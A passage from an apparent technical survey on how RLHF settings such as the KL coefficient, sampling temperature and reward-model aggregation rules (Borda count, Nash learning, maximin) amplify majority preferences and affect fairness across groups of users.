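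These figures all assume an evenly split reference policy. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress that β = 1 reproduces the population's shares only in that case, and that real reference policies are far from evenly split. If the reference policy gives the warm answer 20% of the time and 73% of judges prefer it, the best policy at β = 1 gives it 40% of the time, so it gives the minority's answer more often. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the warm answer 99.98% of the time.

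Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference policy very often put nearly all of a pair's probability on one answer. The reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If one answer has 20 more tokens than another, and each extra token has a probability of one half, the longer answer starts out 2^20 (about a million) times less likely. If an 80% majority prefers the longer answer, β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by 4^10, which equals 2^20. The amplification in the table's last row would then only make the two answers equally likely. But there are usually many more ways to word a long answer than a short one, so comparing two exact texts overstates the disadvantage of long answers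 as a group.

The exponential form also depends on the training method. Calandriello and colleagues describe identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO that uses the probability of winning a comparison in the exponent instead of a Bradley-Terry score. If two answers appear equally often in the comparisons and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the odds of the majority's answer under IPO are e^((p − 0.5)/β), where p is the share who prefer it. At β = 0.1, the model gives the answer preferred by an 80% majority 95% of the time, and a unanimously preferred answer 99.3% of the time.

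Under the Bradley-Terry model, a unanimous vote implies an infinite gap in scores, which overwhelms the KL penalty at any β. Many datasets contain only one vote per pair, so the vote on each pair is always unanimous. Calandriello and colleagues report a warning that DPO can end up giving the same answer every time for this kind of reason, whereas a separately trained reward model tends to smooth the scores.

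### Why β means little on its own

Suppose all the judges share the same values and the same rationality coefficient b. If they value one answer u points more than the other, the share of votes for it is σ(b · u). A designer who assumes b̂ infers a gap of b · u/b̂. Dividing that by β, as in the formula for the best policy, gives

log-odds of the best policy = log-odds of the reference policy + b · u/(b̂ · β).

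This is why b̂ and β affect the policy only through their product. Setting b̂ to 1 and β to 0.1 gives the same policy as setting b̂ to 0.1 and β to 1. A designer who believes that judges are ten times as erratic as the standard formula implies therefore amplifies majorities as much as one who lowers the KL coefficient tenfold, though the two would describe their choices quite differently.

The true b is in the numerator. If judges become more consistent, the policy becomes more one-sided, even if nobody's values have changed.

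Developers can also rescale the scores after fitting them. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) divides the training objective by the scale of the reward and shows that only the ratio of the penalty to that scale affects the result. A team that multiplies every score by 5 and sets β to 0.5 gets the same policy as a team that leaves the scores alone and sets β to 0.1. So a published β for training with a separate reward model means little unless the team also publishes the scale of its scores. DPO has no separate scores to rescale, and its β acts directly on the log-odds of the votes, so its published values are easier to compare.

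Repeated training lowers the effective β. Some developers train a model, make the result the new reference policy, and train again on the same reward. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(r/β). *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that m rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/m, so five rounds at a seemingly cautious 0.5 equal one round at 0.1.

Xiao and colleagues use this dependence on scale to partly defend small values of β. If a reward model has shrunk every true gap to a tenth of its size, β = 0.1 restores the population's shares exactly. They suggest that β can correct for a badly calibrated reward model, in which case it would introduce little bias of its own. But they also say that reward models typically overfit, and an overfitted model trained on one vote per pair tends to exaggerate gaps, which would take a β above 1 to correct.

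### Variety and loyalty

The KL penalty combines two quantities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* separates them:

−KL = H(π) + Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y).

The first term, H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y), is the entropy, which measures how varied the policy's answers are. It is 0 for a policy that always gives the same answer and 0.69 for an even split between two. The second term is the average log-probability of the policy's answers under the reference policy. Its negative is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the policy mostly gives answers that the reference policy would often give.

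Standard training multiplies both terms by β. A developer who raises β to get more varied answers also ties the model more closely to the reference policy, and one who lowers β to escape the reference policy's habits also loses variety. Slocum and colleagues propose a method called Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy its own coefficient, α, and leaves β on the cross-entropy. The best policy becomes

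π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α).

Standard training is the special case α = β. The table uses the earlier example, in which the reference policy gives the warm answer 20% of the time and 73% of judges prefer it.

| Training | Share of warm answers |
|---|---|
| Standard, β = 1 | 40% |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 99.98% |
| Separate coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 70% |

A standard β of about 0.42 would give exactly 73% here, but the required value depends on the votes and the reference policy, so no single β does this for every prompt.

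Slocum and colleagues attribute majority amplification to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximizing the average score causes the amplification and that the KL penalty only resists it. The formula supports the second account, since raising β always weakens the effect of the votes. Xiao and colleagues show that with no penalty, the model would always give the answer preferred by a 51% majority. The remaining criticism of the penalty is that a developer cannot use it to protect variety without also favouring the reference policy.

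Dropping the penalty for departing from the reference policy doesn't work well either. Xiao and colleagues show that using entropy as the only regularizer, with a coefficient of 1, makes the policy match the reward model's preferences exactly. When they trained Llama-2-7B this way, it sometimes produced unnatural text, including one output that repeated the word "thank" well over a hundred times. Almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and without a reference policy only the reward model keeps the policy away from them. They therefore restored the usual penalty for answers to which the reference policy assigns very low probability.

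Variety also has practical uses unrelated to representing people. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another, and only the less popular one works. At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that favors neither technique, the model tries the less popular one 1.7% of the time. The chance that it tries this technique at least once in ten attempts is 16%, compared with 99% if it had kept the original 60/40 split.

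### Adding the sampling temperature

The sampling temperature T applies another exponent, 1/T, after training. When each answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test, the chance of each answer is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1/T) · p^(1/(βT)).

With an even reference policy, β and T also affect the output only through their product. At β = 0.1, an answer with 55% of the votes appears 88% of the time at T = 1 and 95% of the time at T = 0.7.

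Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and three other policies receive 20%, 15% and 10%. Suppose a developer has trained a model with β = 1 and a reference model that gives all four answers equal probability. At T = 1, the model gives each answer with probability equal to its share of support. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are 81%, 11%, 6% and 3%. Near T = 0, every user gets the minimum wage answer, and this would also happen if only 26% of people supported it and no other policy had more than 25%. If the developer had trained with β = 0.1, the minimum wage would already appear 99.996% of the time at T = 1, so the operator's choice of a temperature between 0 and 1 would hardly matter.

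The lottery represents the population better, but it doesn't necessarily serve individual users better. If 73% of users like warm answers and the model always gives one, 73% get what they like. If the model instead gives warm answers at random 73% of the time, only 61% do, because many users on each side get the answer the other side prefers. The majority rule disappoints the same 27% every time, while the lottery disappoints more users on average, but not always the same ones. For a question about income inequality, where users may want to learn what people think and many may rely on the same model, Slocum and colleagues prefer answers that reflect the range of views.

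Kang's results give developers a statistical reason to look only at the winning answer. Under certain conditions, identifying the best answer with an average loss below ε takes a number of comparisons that grows only with log(1/ε), while existing guarantees for recovering the full set of probabilities require a number proportional to 1/ε. Developers can thus identify the leading answer long before they can measure its lead. One condition is that the best answer leads every alternative by a fixed minimum margin, so the results do not cover close contests, where the choice between a lottery and a winner matters most.

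Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that when goals are uncertain or likely to change, designers should train a system without building in one set of preferences and apply preferences afterwards, as an operator might try to do by adjusting T. Gans also finds that building preferences in can be better when users struggle to apply their own, because it saves effort. Applying preferences afterwards is also harder with long answers, because adjusting T cannot reliably undo the effect of β.

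### Tokens and whole answers

The KL coefficient acts on the probability of a whole answer, while ordinary sampling temperature acts on one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two are equivalent. Consider the chance of a particular first token. With a temperature applied to whole answers, each complete answer that begins with that token has its probability raised to the power 1/T, and the chance is proportional to the sum of the results:

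Σ p(answer)^(1/T).

With token-by-token temperature, the probabilities are added first and the sum is raised to the power:

(Σ p(answer))^(1/T).

The two expressions can favour different answers. Suppose a trained model gives one blunt answer with probability 40% and three differently worded warm answers with probability 20% each. The first token determines whether the answer is warm or blunt.

| Temperature | Warm answers, token by token | Warm answers, whole-answer temperature |
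|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 55% | 68% |
| T = 1 | 60% | 60% |
| T = 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature applied to each token favours the more common style, because the choice of the first token depends on the total probability of all the answers that could follow from it. A low temperature applied to whole answers instead favours the single most probable answer, which here is in the less common style. Which group gains from a low temperature can therefore depend on whether its members all phrase their view in the same way.

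Token-by-token temperature requires only the probabilities of the next token. Whole-answer temperature is much harder to apply because it requires a sum over every possible continuation, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) explains. Karan and Du approximate whole-answer temperature by repeatedly rewriting an answer from a random point and accepting or rejecting each new version according to its probability.

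After training with β = 0.1, setting T = 10 restores a population's shares if answers are a single token and the reference policy is uniform, but it can make longer text incoherent. Suppose the one sensible next token has a probability of 99% and 50,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. At T = 10, the chance of drawing the sensible token falls below one in ten thousand. Soft Preference Learning avoids this by training the model towards a whole-answer temperature of α/β, which keeps complete answers in the same order of probability. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, it preserved fluency far better than high token temperatures did.

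### When training stops short

These results describe the best possible policy, which real training only approaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) places practical RLHF between the two extremes of β, where the policy moves enough to improve behaviour but stays where the reward model is reliable. Developers often stop training early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. Lambert notes that researchers watch the KL divergence closely during training, and that a run with a higher penalty may take more steps to cover the same distance. A model trained with β = 0.1 may therefore amplify majorities much less than the table predicts.

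Stopping early doesn't remove the problem because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, the policy is still moving towards the same one-sided target. That target can also be close to the reference policy. If the reference policy splits evenly between two answers, a policy that always gives one of them has a KL divergence from it of only 0.69. If the reference policy already gave the warm answer 73% of the time, eliminating the blunt answer would mean a divergence of 0.31.

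Imperfect training can make a policy more one-sided than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models in which each token depends only on the one before it, which makes them too simple to represent the ideal policy. Across eight randomly generated starting models, training with β = 0.02 produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but with very little variety. On average, 70% of the probability would have had to move to different outputs to match the ideal policy. Another policy of the same type would have needed only 36% to move, but training did not lead to it because it produced fewer valid outputs. Large language models are far more flexible, so it is unclear how strongly this effect applies to them.

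### When amplification helps

Amplification is useful if the minority is wrong. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of recognizing the correct boiling point of water. A model that returned the judges' shares would give the wrong figure one time in five, while a model with β = 0.1 would do so about once in a million. Slocum and colleagues accept this point and compare a low temperature to a majority vote that removes random error. They note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the Anthropic dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to noise. They suggest this is one reason their models performed worse when α was large.

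The same operation magnifies slight preferences, as though the less popular choice were an error. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms between which people are nearly indifferent. If 55% of judges pick one, a model at β = 0.1 uses it 88% of the time, and at β = 0.01 the other word almost disappears. They connect this to a 2024 finding that words favoured by ChatGPT became far more common in academic papers after its release.

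Votes alone often can't show a developer which kind of disagreement they are facing, as Saravanan and colleagues proved for anonymous comparisons. A developer who knew the kind would still need a different β for each kind of question, but standard training applies one β to every prompt. A β low enough to remove careless mistakes about boiling points also removes most of the blunt answers that 27 of the 100 judges wanted.

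## Formal results: combining people and reward models into one score

When people vote between two answers, the more popular one is easy to identify, but with three or more, the same votes can support different winners depending on how they are counted. A developer who fits one reward model to everyone's votes is choosing a way of counting them, usually without noticing.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

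Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to people who disagree ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the votes when it meets the other answers one at a time. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics back to Zermelo and give a short proof. Setting the derivative of the training loss with respect to the score r(y) to zero gives

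average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y over z),

where both averages run over the answers z that y could meet. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(y), and it is the same function for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited votes and a model that can give each answer any score. It doesn't assume that anyone chooses in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes.

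Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours.

| People | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Red | Green | Blue |
| Three | Blue | Red | Green |

Each colour takes part in ten votes. Red wins seven of them, blue six and green two. Red therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best. Red's best-fitting score is 0.31 points above blue's. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the trained model answers "red" 95% of the time.

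If nobody had asked about green, the same people would have voted three to two for blue, and the model would answer "blue" 98% of the time. So an answer that is nobody's favourite can decide which of the other two wins, depending on how often it is drawn for comparison. If red and blue are equally common, red overtakes blue once green makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn.

Language models make this problem worse because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase counts as a separate opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives answers less weight in the training loss when many similar answers exist. Adding a near-copy then hardly changes the scores, though someone still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

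Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red the wrong result, since a majority prefers blue to either alternative. But nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. They also report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. This step looks like data cleaning, but it changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many other answers each answer beats. Blue then wins instead of red, the compromise.

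Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the three who like blue best falsely rank red last, blue still gets six points, but red falls to four and green rises to five, so blue wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues worry more that votes don't show how much people care. They imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its mostly wealthy customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers lose 0.1 points from reading about it and 20% gain 2 points. The average gain is 0.32 points, yet 80% vote against it. Ordinary regression on numerical ratings would recover the average, but only if people use the rating scale in the same way.

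### Scores that reverse a unanimous vote

Borda count at least respects unanimity. In the example, everyone prefers red to green, and red scores higher. A real reward model can violate even unanimity, because it calculates all the scores from the answers' features using one set of parameters, so the scores can't vary independently.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies this problem by treating written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as voters. Ge and others showed in 2024 that if the score is a weighted sum of features, the best-fitting weights can give one answer a higher score than another that is both more helpful and less toxic. This can happen because the same weights must fit every comparison. Comparisons that are common, or between answers with very different features, contribute most to the loss, so fitting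 them can mean ranking two similar answers wrongly, even when all the voters agree on which is better.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width of two or more. They recover unanimity for weighted sums by changing the data instead of the formula. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, and the two answers in each comparison always differ by the same amount, the fitted score respects every unanimous preference, though it can still contradict a majority.

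These proofs show that reversals can happen but don't establish how often they do. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a penalty for each unanimous or majority preference that the weighted sum gets wrong. On a real dataset that records each annotator's choices, their method made 16% fewer such errors than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. They also describe a 2025 method that reweights the Bradley-Terry loss by majority verdicts. If the model can give each answer any score, this method produces Copeland's rule and respects both unanimous and majority preferences.

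Sometimes no score can respect every majority. Even when each person's ranking is consistent, a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a model may encounter more of these cycles when it can distinguish more features.

### How much satisfaction the votes can lose

Gölz and colleagues ask how far a method can fall short of the highest possible average satisfaction. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and votes according to a Bradley-Terry model with the same b. As with Ana and Ben, this builds in a comparison between people. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, average satisfaction is half what it could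 have been.

If each person contributes one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)),

however many people vote. At b = 5 this is 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933, or about 2.53. For large b it is close to b/2.

The proof uses a population whose votes don't reveal which answer is best. Suppose b = 5 and there are very many possible answers. About 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority votes for the special answer 99% of the time and the majority votes against it 62% of the time, so the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer. The votes therefore can't distinguish the special answer from the others, although its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

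The guarantee gets worse as individual judges become more consistent, because near-certain votes carry little information about how much someone cares. This is also why noisier judges produce a better ranking in Shirali and colleagues' example. At b = 5, a preference of 1 point moves a person's vote 49 percentage points away from an even split, and a preference of 0.1 points moves it 12. The first preference is ten times as strong but has only four times the effect. At b = 1, the shifts are 23 and 2.5 percentage points, so the stronger preference has about nine times the effect, and votes reflect the strength of preferences much more closely.

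| b | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Noisy judges have the disadvantage that developers need more votes, since a shift of 2.5 points takes far more votes to detect than one of 12. The table doesn't reflect this because it is calculated for unlimited votes. Developers could also keep track of who cast each vote. When people answer two or more comparisons, the lower bound applies only to methods that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other answer, which include most sensible voting rules.

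Without a KL limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion then grows at least in proportion to b and at most in proportion to b². With the limit, distortion can grow exponentially in b.

An example with three answers, X, Y and Z, shows how. Let b = 5. A majority of 97% values X, Y and Z at 0.2, 0 and 1, and a minority of 3% values them at 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z, so the scores of X and Y depend on how often each beats Z. Y beats Z slightly more often than X does, because the minority strongly prefers Y to Z, so Y gets a higher score than X. This matters only because the model can't move to Z. The reference policy almost never gives Z and splits its answers evenly between X and Y, and the KL limit of log 2 is too small for training to move the policy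 to Z. Training therefore moves the policy to Y, whose average value is 0.03, when it could have moved to X, whose average value is 0.19, or about 6.5 times as high. With b = 10, X worth 0.1 to the majority and a minority of only 0.02%, the average value of X is about 500 times that of Y.

The example depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the two match, as they roughly do when developers collect comparisons of the model's own answers. But they find that distortion can grow without limit, even at a fixed b, if the two answers in a comparison are not chosen independently.

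### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model of how often people prefer one answer to another, instead of scoring each answer individually. It then treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces an answer, and the one whose answer people are more likely to prefer wins. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

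The equilibrium is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery when there is no KL penalty and the list of answers is finite. An answer that beats every other by majority gets a probability of 100%, as blue does in the colour example. If three answers beat one another in a symmetrical cycle, each gets a probability of one third. A reward model fitted to the same cycle would ideally give all three equal scores, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that small chance effects in training would probably put one answer slightly ahead, and further training would then favour it.

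Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a KL limit. Let V be the average satisfaction from the equilibrium policy and V* that from the best policy within the same limit. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its games against every permitted opponent, including the best policy. The logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, and between 0 and b its average slope is s = (σ(b) − 1/2)/b. These two slopes give straight-line limits on how often one policy can beat another, which lead to

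0 ≤ b · (V/4 − s · V*).

So V*/V is at most 1/(4s), which equals the lower bound. In the example with X, Y and Z, Nash learning compares X and Y directly and chooses X because it wins 71% of the time.

But low distortion doesn't protect minorities. Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives the majority's choice between two answers, just as RLHF does. In the colour example, it always gives blue, the last choice of two people in five. Its distortion guarantee is about average satisfaction, which can be high even when some people get nothing they want.

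### From the average to the worst-off

A developer who cares how satisfaction is distributed can score each answer separately for each group and then combine the scores. The aggregation temperature τ determines how much the lowest score counts. The formula from Hahami and colleagues can be interpreted as a game against an opponent who tries to make every answer look bad.

Suppose there are n groups with scores r₁ to rₙ. The opponent chooses a weight w for each group, preferring groups with low scores, but pays a KL penalty for departing from equal weights. The opponent's problem is to

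minimize Σ wᵢ · rᵢ + τ · Σ wᵢ · log(n · wᵢ), subject to Σ wᵢ = 1.

With a multiplier λ on the constraint, as in the earlier derivations, the solution satisfies

rᵢ + τ · (log(n · wᵢ) + 1) + λ = 0,

so each weight is proportional to e^(−rᵢ/τ). If M is the average of e^(−r/τ) over the groups, then log(n · wᵢ) = −rᵢ/τ − log M. Putting this back into the opponent's problem cancels the terms in rᵢ and leaves

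combined score = −τ · log M,

which is the soft minimum. When τ is large, changing the weights costs the opponent too much, and the result is close to the average minus the variance of the scores divided by 2τ. When τ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the group with the lowest score. The result is never more than τ · log n above that score.

Suppose an assistant explains a technical topic to novices and experts. Answer A, a gentle introduction, scores 1.0 for novices and 0.2 for experts. Answer B, a compromise, scores 0.55 and 0.5.

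| τ | Score of A | Score of B | Winner | Experts' weight in A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (average) | 0.600 | 0.525 | A | 50% |
| 10 | 0.592 | 0.525 | A | 52% |
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.525 | B | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.522 | B | 99.97% |
| Near 0 (minimum) | 0.200 | 0.500 | B | 100% |

The ranking flips at τ = 1.04, even though the facts about the novices and the experts stay the same, because τ sets how large a loss to novices a developer will accept to help the experts.

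Economists have studied the same trade-off for incomes. Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed this formula in the 1970s as a measure of inequality aversion, with 1/τ as the degree of aversion. If one group is a point worse off than another, a small gain for the worse-off group counts e^(1/τ) times as much as the same gain for the other, which is 2.7 times at τ = 1 and about 22,000 times at τ = 0.1. Anthony Atkinson's better-known measure uses powers instead of exponentials, but applying his formula to e^r with an inequality aversion of 1 + 1/τ and taking the logarithm gives the soft minimum.

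The units matter here too. A developer who uses τ = 1.5 will choose A. If the same developer halves b̂, every inferred score doubles, and the developer will choose B even though τ and the votes haven't changed.

### Groups and ensembles in training

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) combines people's scores with a parameter α that corresponds to −1/τ. An α of 0 gives the average, and a very negative α prioritizes the worst-off. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses that extreme. At each step, its algorithm finds the group that the current policy serves worst and trains the policy to raise that group's score. This rule, known as maximin, comes from egalitarian theories of social choice.

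In a small test with film reviews, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while maximin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority had no preference about length and the minority had none about sentiment.

They also tested a model with seven billion parameters on groups with different tastes. With ten majority users for each minority user, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. In one comparison, a policy trained on such unbalanced data beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The maximin policy scored 57.5% and 60%, respectively. GPT-4 stood in for the annotators and judged the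 results on only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Other rules fall between the average and the minimum. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that an average can hide a group's needs and that a minimum may be too cautious. It tests a rule that uses the average when groups do about equally well and otherwise gives more weight to groups with low past scores. The weights depend on a temperature fixed at 0.1, so a group with a past score of 0.6 gets more than seven times the weight of a group with 0.8.

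The soft minimum can also combine scores from an ensemble, meaning several versions of the same reward model. Using only the lowest score prevents the policy from exploiting an error that only one model makes. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied similar caution to a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, trained on a mixture of votes about helpfulness and votes about harmlessness. Penalizing answers with a wide range made the model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

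A low score from one reward model in an ensemble is a sign that the other scores may be wrong, and experiments can show how much caution gives the best results. But a low score for a group of people may accurately reflect a loss to them, and better measurement won't show how much that loss should count.

### Can scores be compared between groups?

To average scores across groups, a developer needs a point to mean the same for every group. To use the minimum, the developer must also know which group is worse off. Votes can't show this, because they leave the zero point of each group's scores arbitrary. For example, adding 0.9 to all the experts' scores fits their votes equally well. A then scores 1.0 and 1.1, and B scores 0.55 and 1.4. A's average is still higher than B's by the same margin, but now its minimum is higher too.

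One reply is to put every group's scores on the same scale. *APPA* (2026) keeps them between 0 and 1, and also gives more weight to groups that have done badly. A shared scale makes it possible to combine the scores, but it assumes that every group has the same amount to gain or lose. A group with mild preferences then counts as much as one with strong preferences.

Another reply is to measure each group's gain over the reference policy, so that zero means no change. If that policy gives A and B equally often, choosing A raises the novices' score by 0.225 points and lowers the experts' by 0.15, and choosing B does the reverse. A then scores higher at every τ, even though the original minimum favoured B. This method treats whatever the reference policy already gives each group as a fair starting point.

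### Should a small group decide?

Maximin ignores the size of groups. If experts made up 1% of users, maximin would still choose B for everyone. One solution is to have the imaginary opponent start from the groups' population shares instead of equal weights. With experts at 1%, A then wins at τ = 0.1, by 0.66 to 0.55, and B wins at τ = 0.05. But as τ approaches zero, the score approaches the strict minimum again, so the worst-off group determines the choice however small it is.

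Defenders of the average can appeal to a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. According to the summary in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), if individuals and society both rank gambles consistently, everyone counts equally, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities.

An egalitarian has to reject one of these conditions. Suppose a coin toss decides between an answer worth 1 to novices and 0 to experts and an answer worth 0 to novices and 1 to experts. Each group expects 0.5 from the toss, so both are indifferent between it and a compromise answer worth 0.5 to each. But a developer who applies the soft minimum to each answer at τ = 0.1 scores the toss at 0.07 and the compromise at 0.5. Chakraborty and colleagues instead average over the policy's answers before taking the minimum, which gives the two options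 equal scores. But this ranks the toss above either answer it could produce, which breaks Harsanyi's condition on gambles. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances or what they receive.

### Who defines the groups?

The number of groups also affects the outcome. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm requires this number in advance. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their votes, refits the models, and repeats. In their experiments it sorted every user correctly after four rounds, but they had built the population from two groups and set the algorithm to find two. With a real population, researchers have no correct number to start from. Within each group, a Bradley-Terry model still combines the members' votes by Borda count, so a minority's preferences can be lost there just as they can in the whole population.

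Halpern and colleagues describe ways to avoid assigning people to fixed groups. One fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's votes. Another combines shared scores differently for each user, though this may reinforce their existing views.

All of these methods need more information than developers often collect. One comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish indifference from strong opposing preferences, as Saravanan and colleagues showed for anonymous votes. No method can then determine which answer a more egalitarian rule should favour. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions, if the developer records which votes came from the same person.

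## Experiments that vary the rationality coefficient

Choices alone reveal only the product of a person's values and their rationality coefficient, so an experiment that varies the assumed coefficient, b̂, needs independent knowledge of what people want. Most researchers get this knowledge by simulating the people. They can then change b̂ and measure how far the inferred goals are from the real ones.

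### Default, fitted and true values

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared three settings of b̂ on a simulated ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles. A robot had to infer how much a simulated person valued each of four colours. The person could demonstrate a route, choose between two routes, or pick the point where the robot should stop along its planned route (an "emergency stop"). The first setting was the default, b̂ = 1, and the second was the true b. For the third, the researchers gave the simulated person known goals and fitted b̂ to 20 responses.

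The experiment measured regret, which is 0 if the robot does as well as one that knows the person's goal and 1 if it does no better than moving at random. When the person chose very erratically, the default coefficient caused much more regret than the fitted one, which performed about as well as the true coefficient. When the person was more reliable than the default implied, using the default did little harm.

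Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with three propositions. The first is that if a person never makes mistakes, the true goal is a maximum likelihood estimate at every b̂, so a low b̂ does no harm. This is too strong, because a different goal with a wider gap between the options can make the same choice more probable. But when such a person chooses between two options, the choice always has a probability of at least one half under the true goal, so it is never strong evidence against that goal.

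The second proposition is that a robot with no initial opinion becomes more confident as b̂ rises, because its belief concentrates on fewer goals. The third concerns mistakes. If the person picks option c when c* was better, the probability of that choice under the true goal r satisfies

P(c) ≤ e^(−b̂(r(c*) − r(c))),

which shrinks exponentially as b̂ grows. Suppose someone picks the worse of two answers that are one point apart. Under the true goal, this mistake has a probability of 38% at b̂ = 0.5, 27% at b̂ = 1 and 0.7% at b̂ = 5. At b̂ = 10 the figure is 0.005%, and a single slip nearly rules out the truth. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate b̂ accurately to err on the low side.

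This advice doesn't carry over directly to language models. All the candidate goals on the grid had the same overall size, so a lower b̂ could only make the robot's inferences less certain. An ordinary reward model has no fixed scale, so halving b̂ strengthens majority amplification unless the developer also doubles β.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by running the interface at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. Fitting b̂ significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and had a larger effect when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. Language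 model developers rely mainly on comparisons, but judging two long answers is much harder than judging two routes with the point values shown on screen. The researchers also assigned the goals, so the study measured how well people carry out instructions, not how reliably they express their own values.

### When errors are systematic

A rationality coefficient describes random errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people whose errors had a pattern. Some ignored the distant future, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and some judged an experience only by its best moment. In 20 small decision problems, an algorithm had to infer from each person's actions which of 64 possible goals they had. An algorithm that assumed random errors, with a rationality coefficient of b̂ = 10, did so badly that ignoring the behaviour could have given better results.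 In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better.

A bias can even help an algorithm that models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same way under all of them, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about which goal the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on the goal, and the algorithm resolved about half of its uncertainty.

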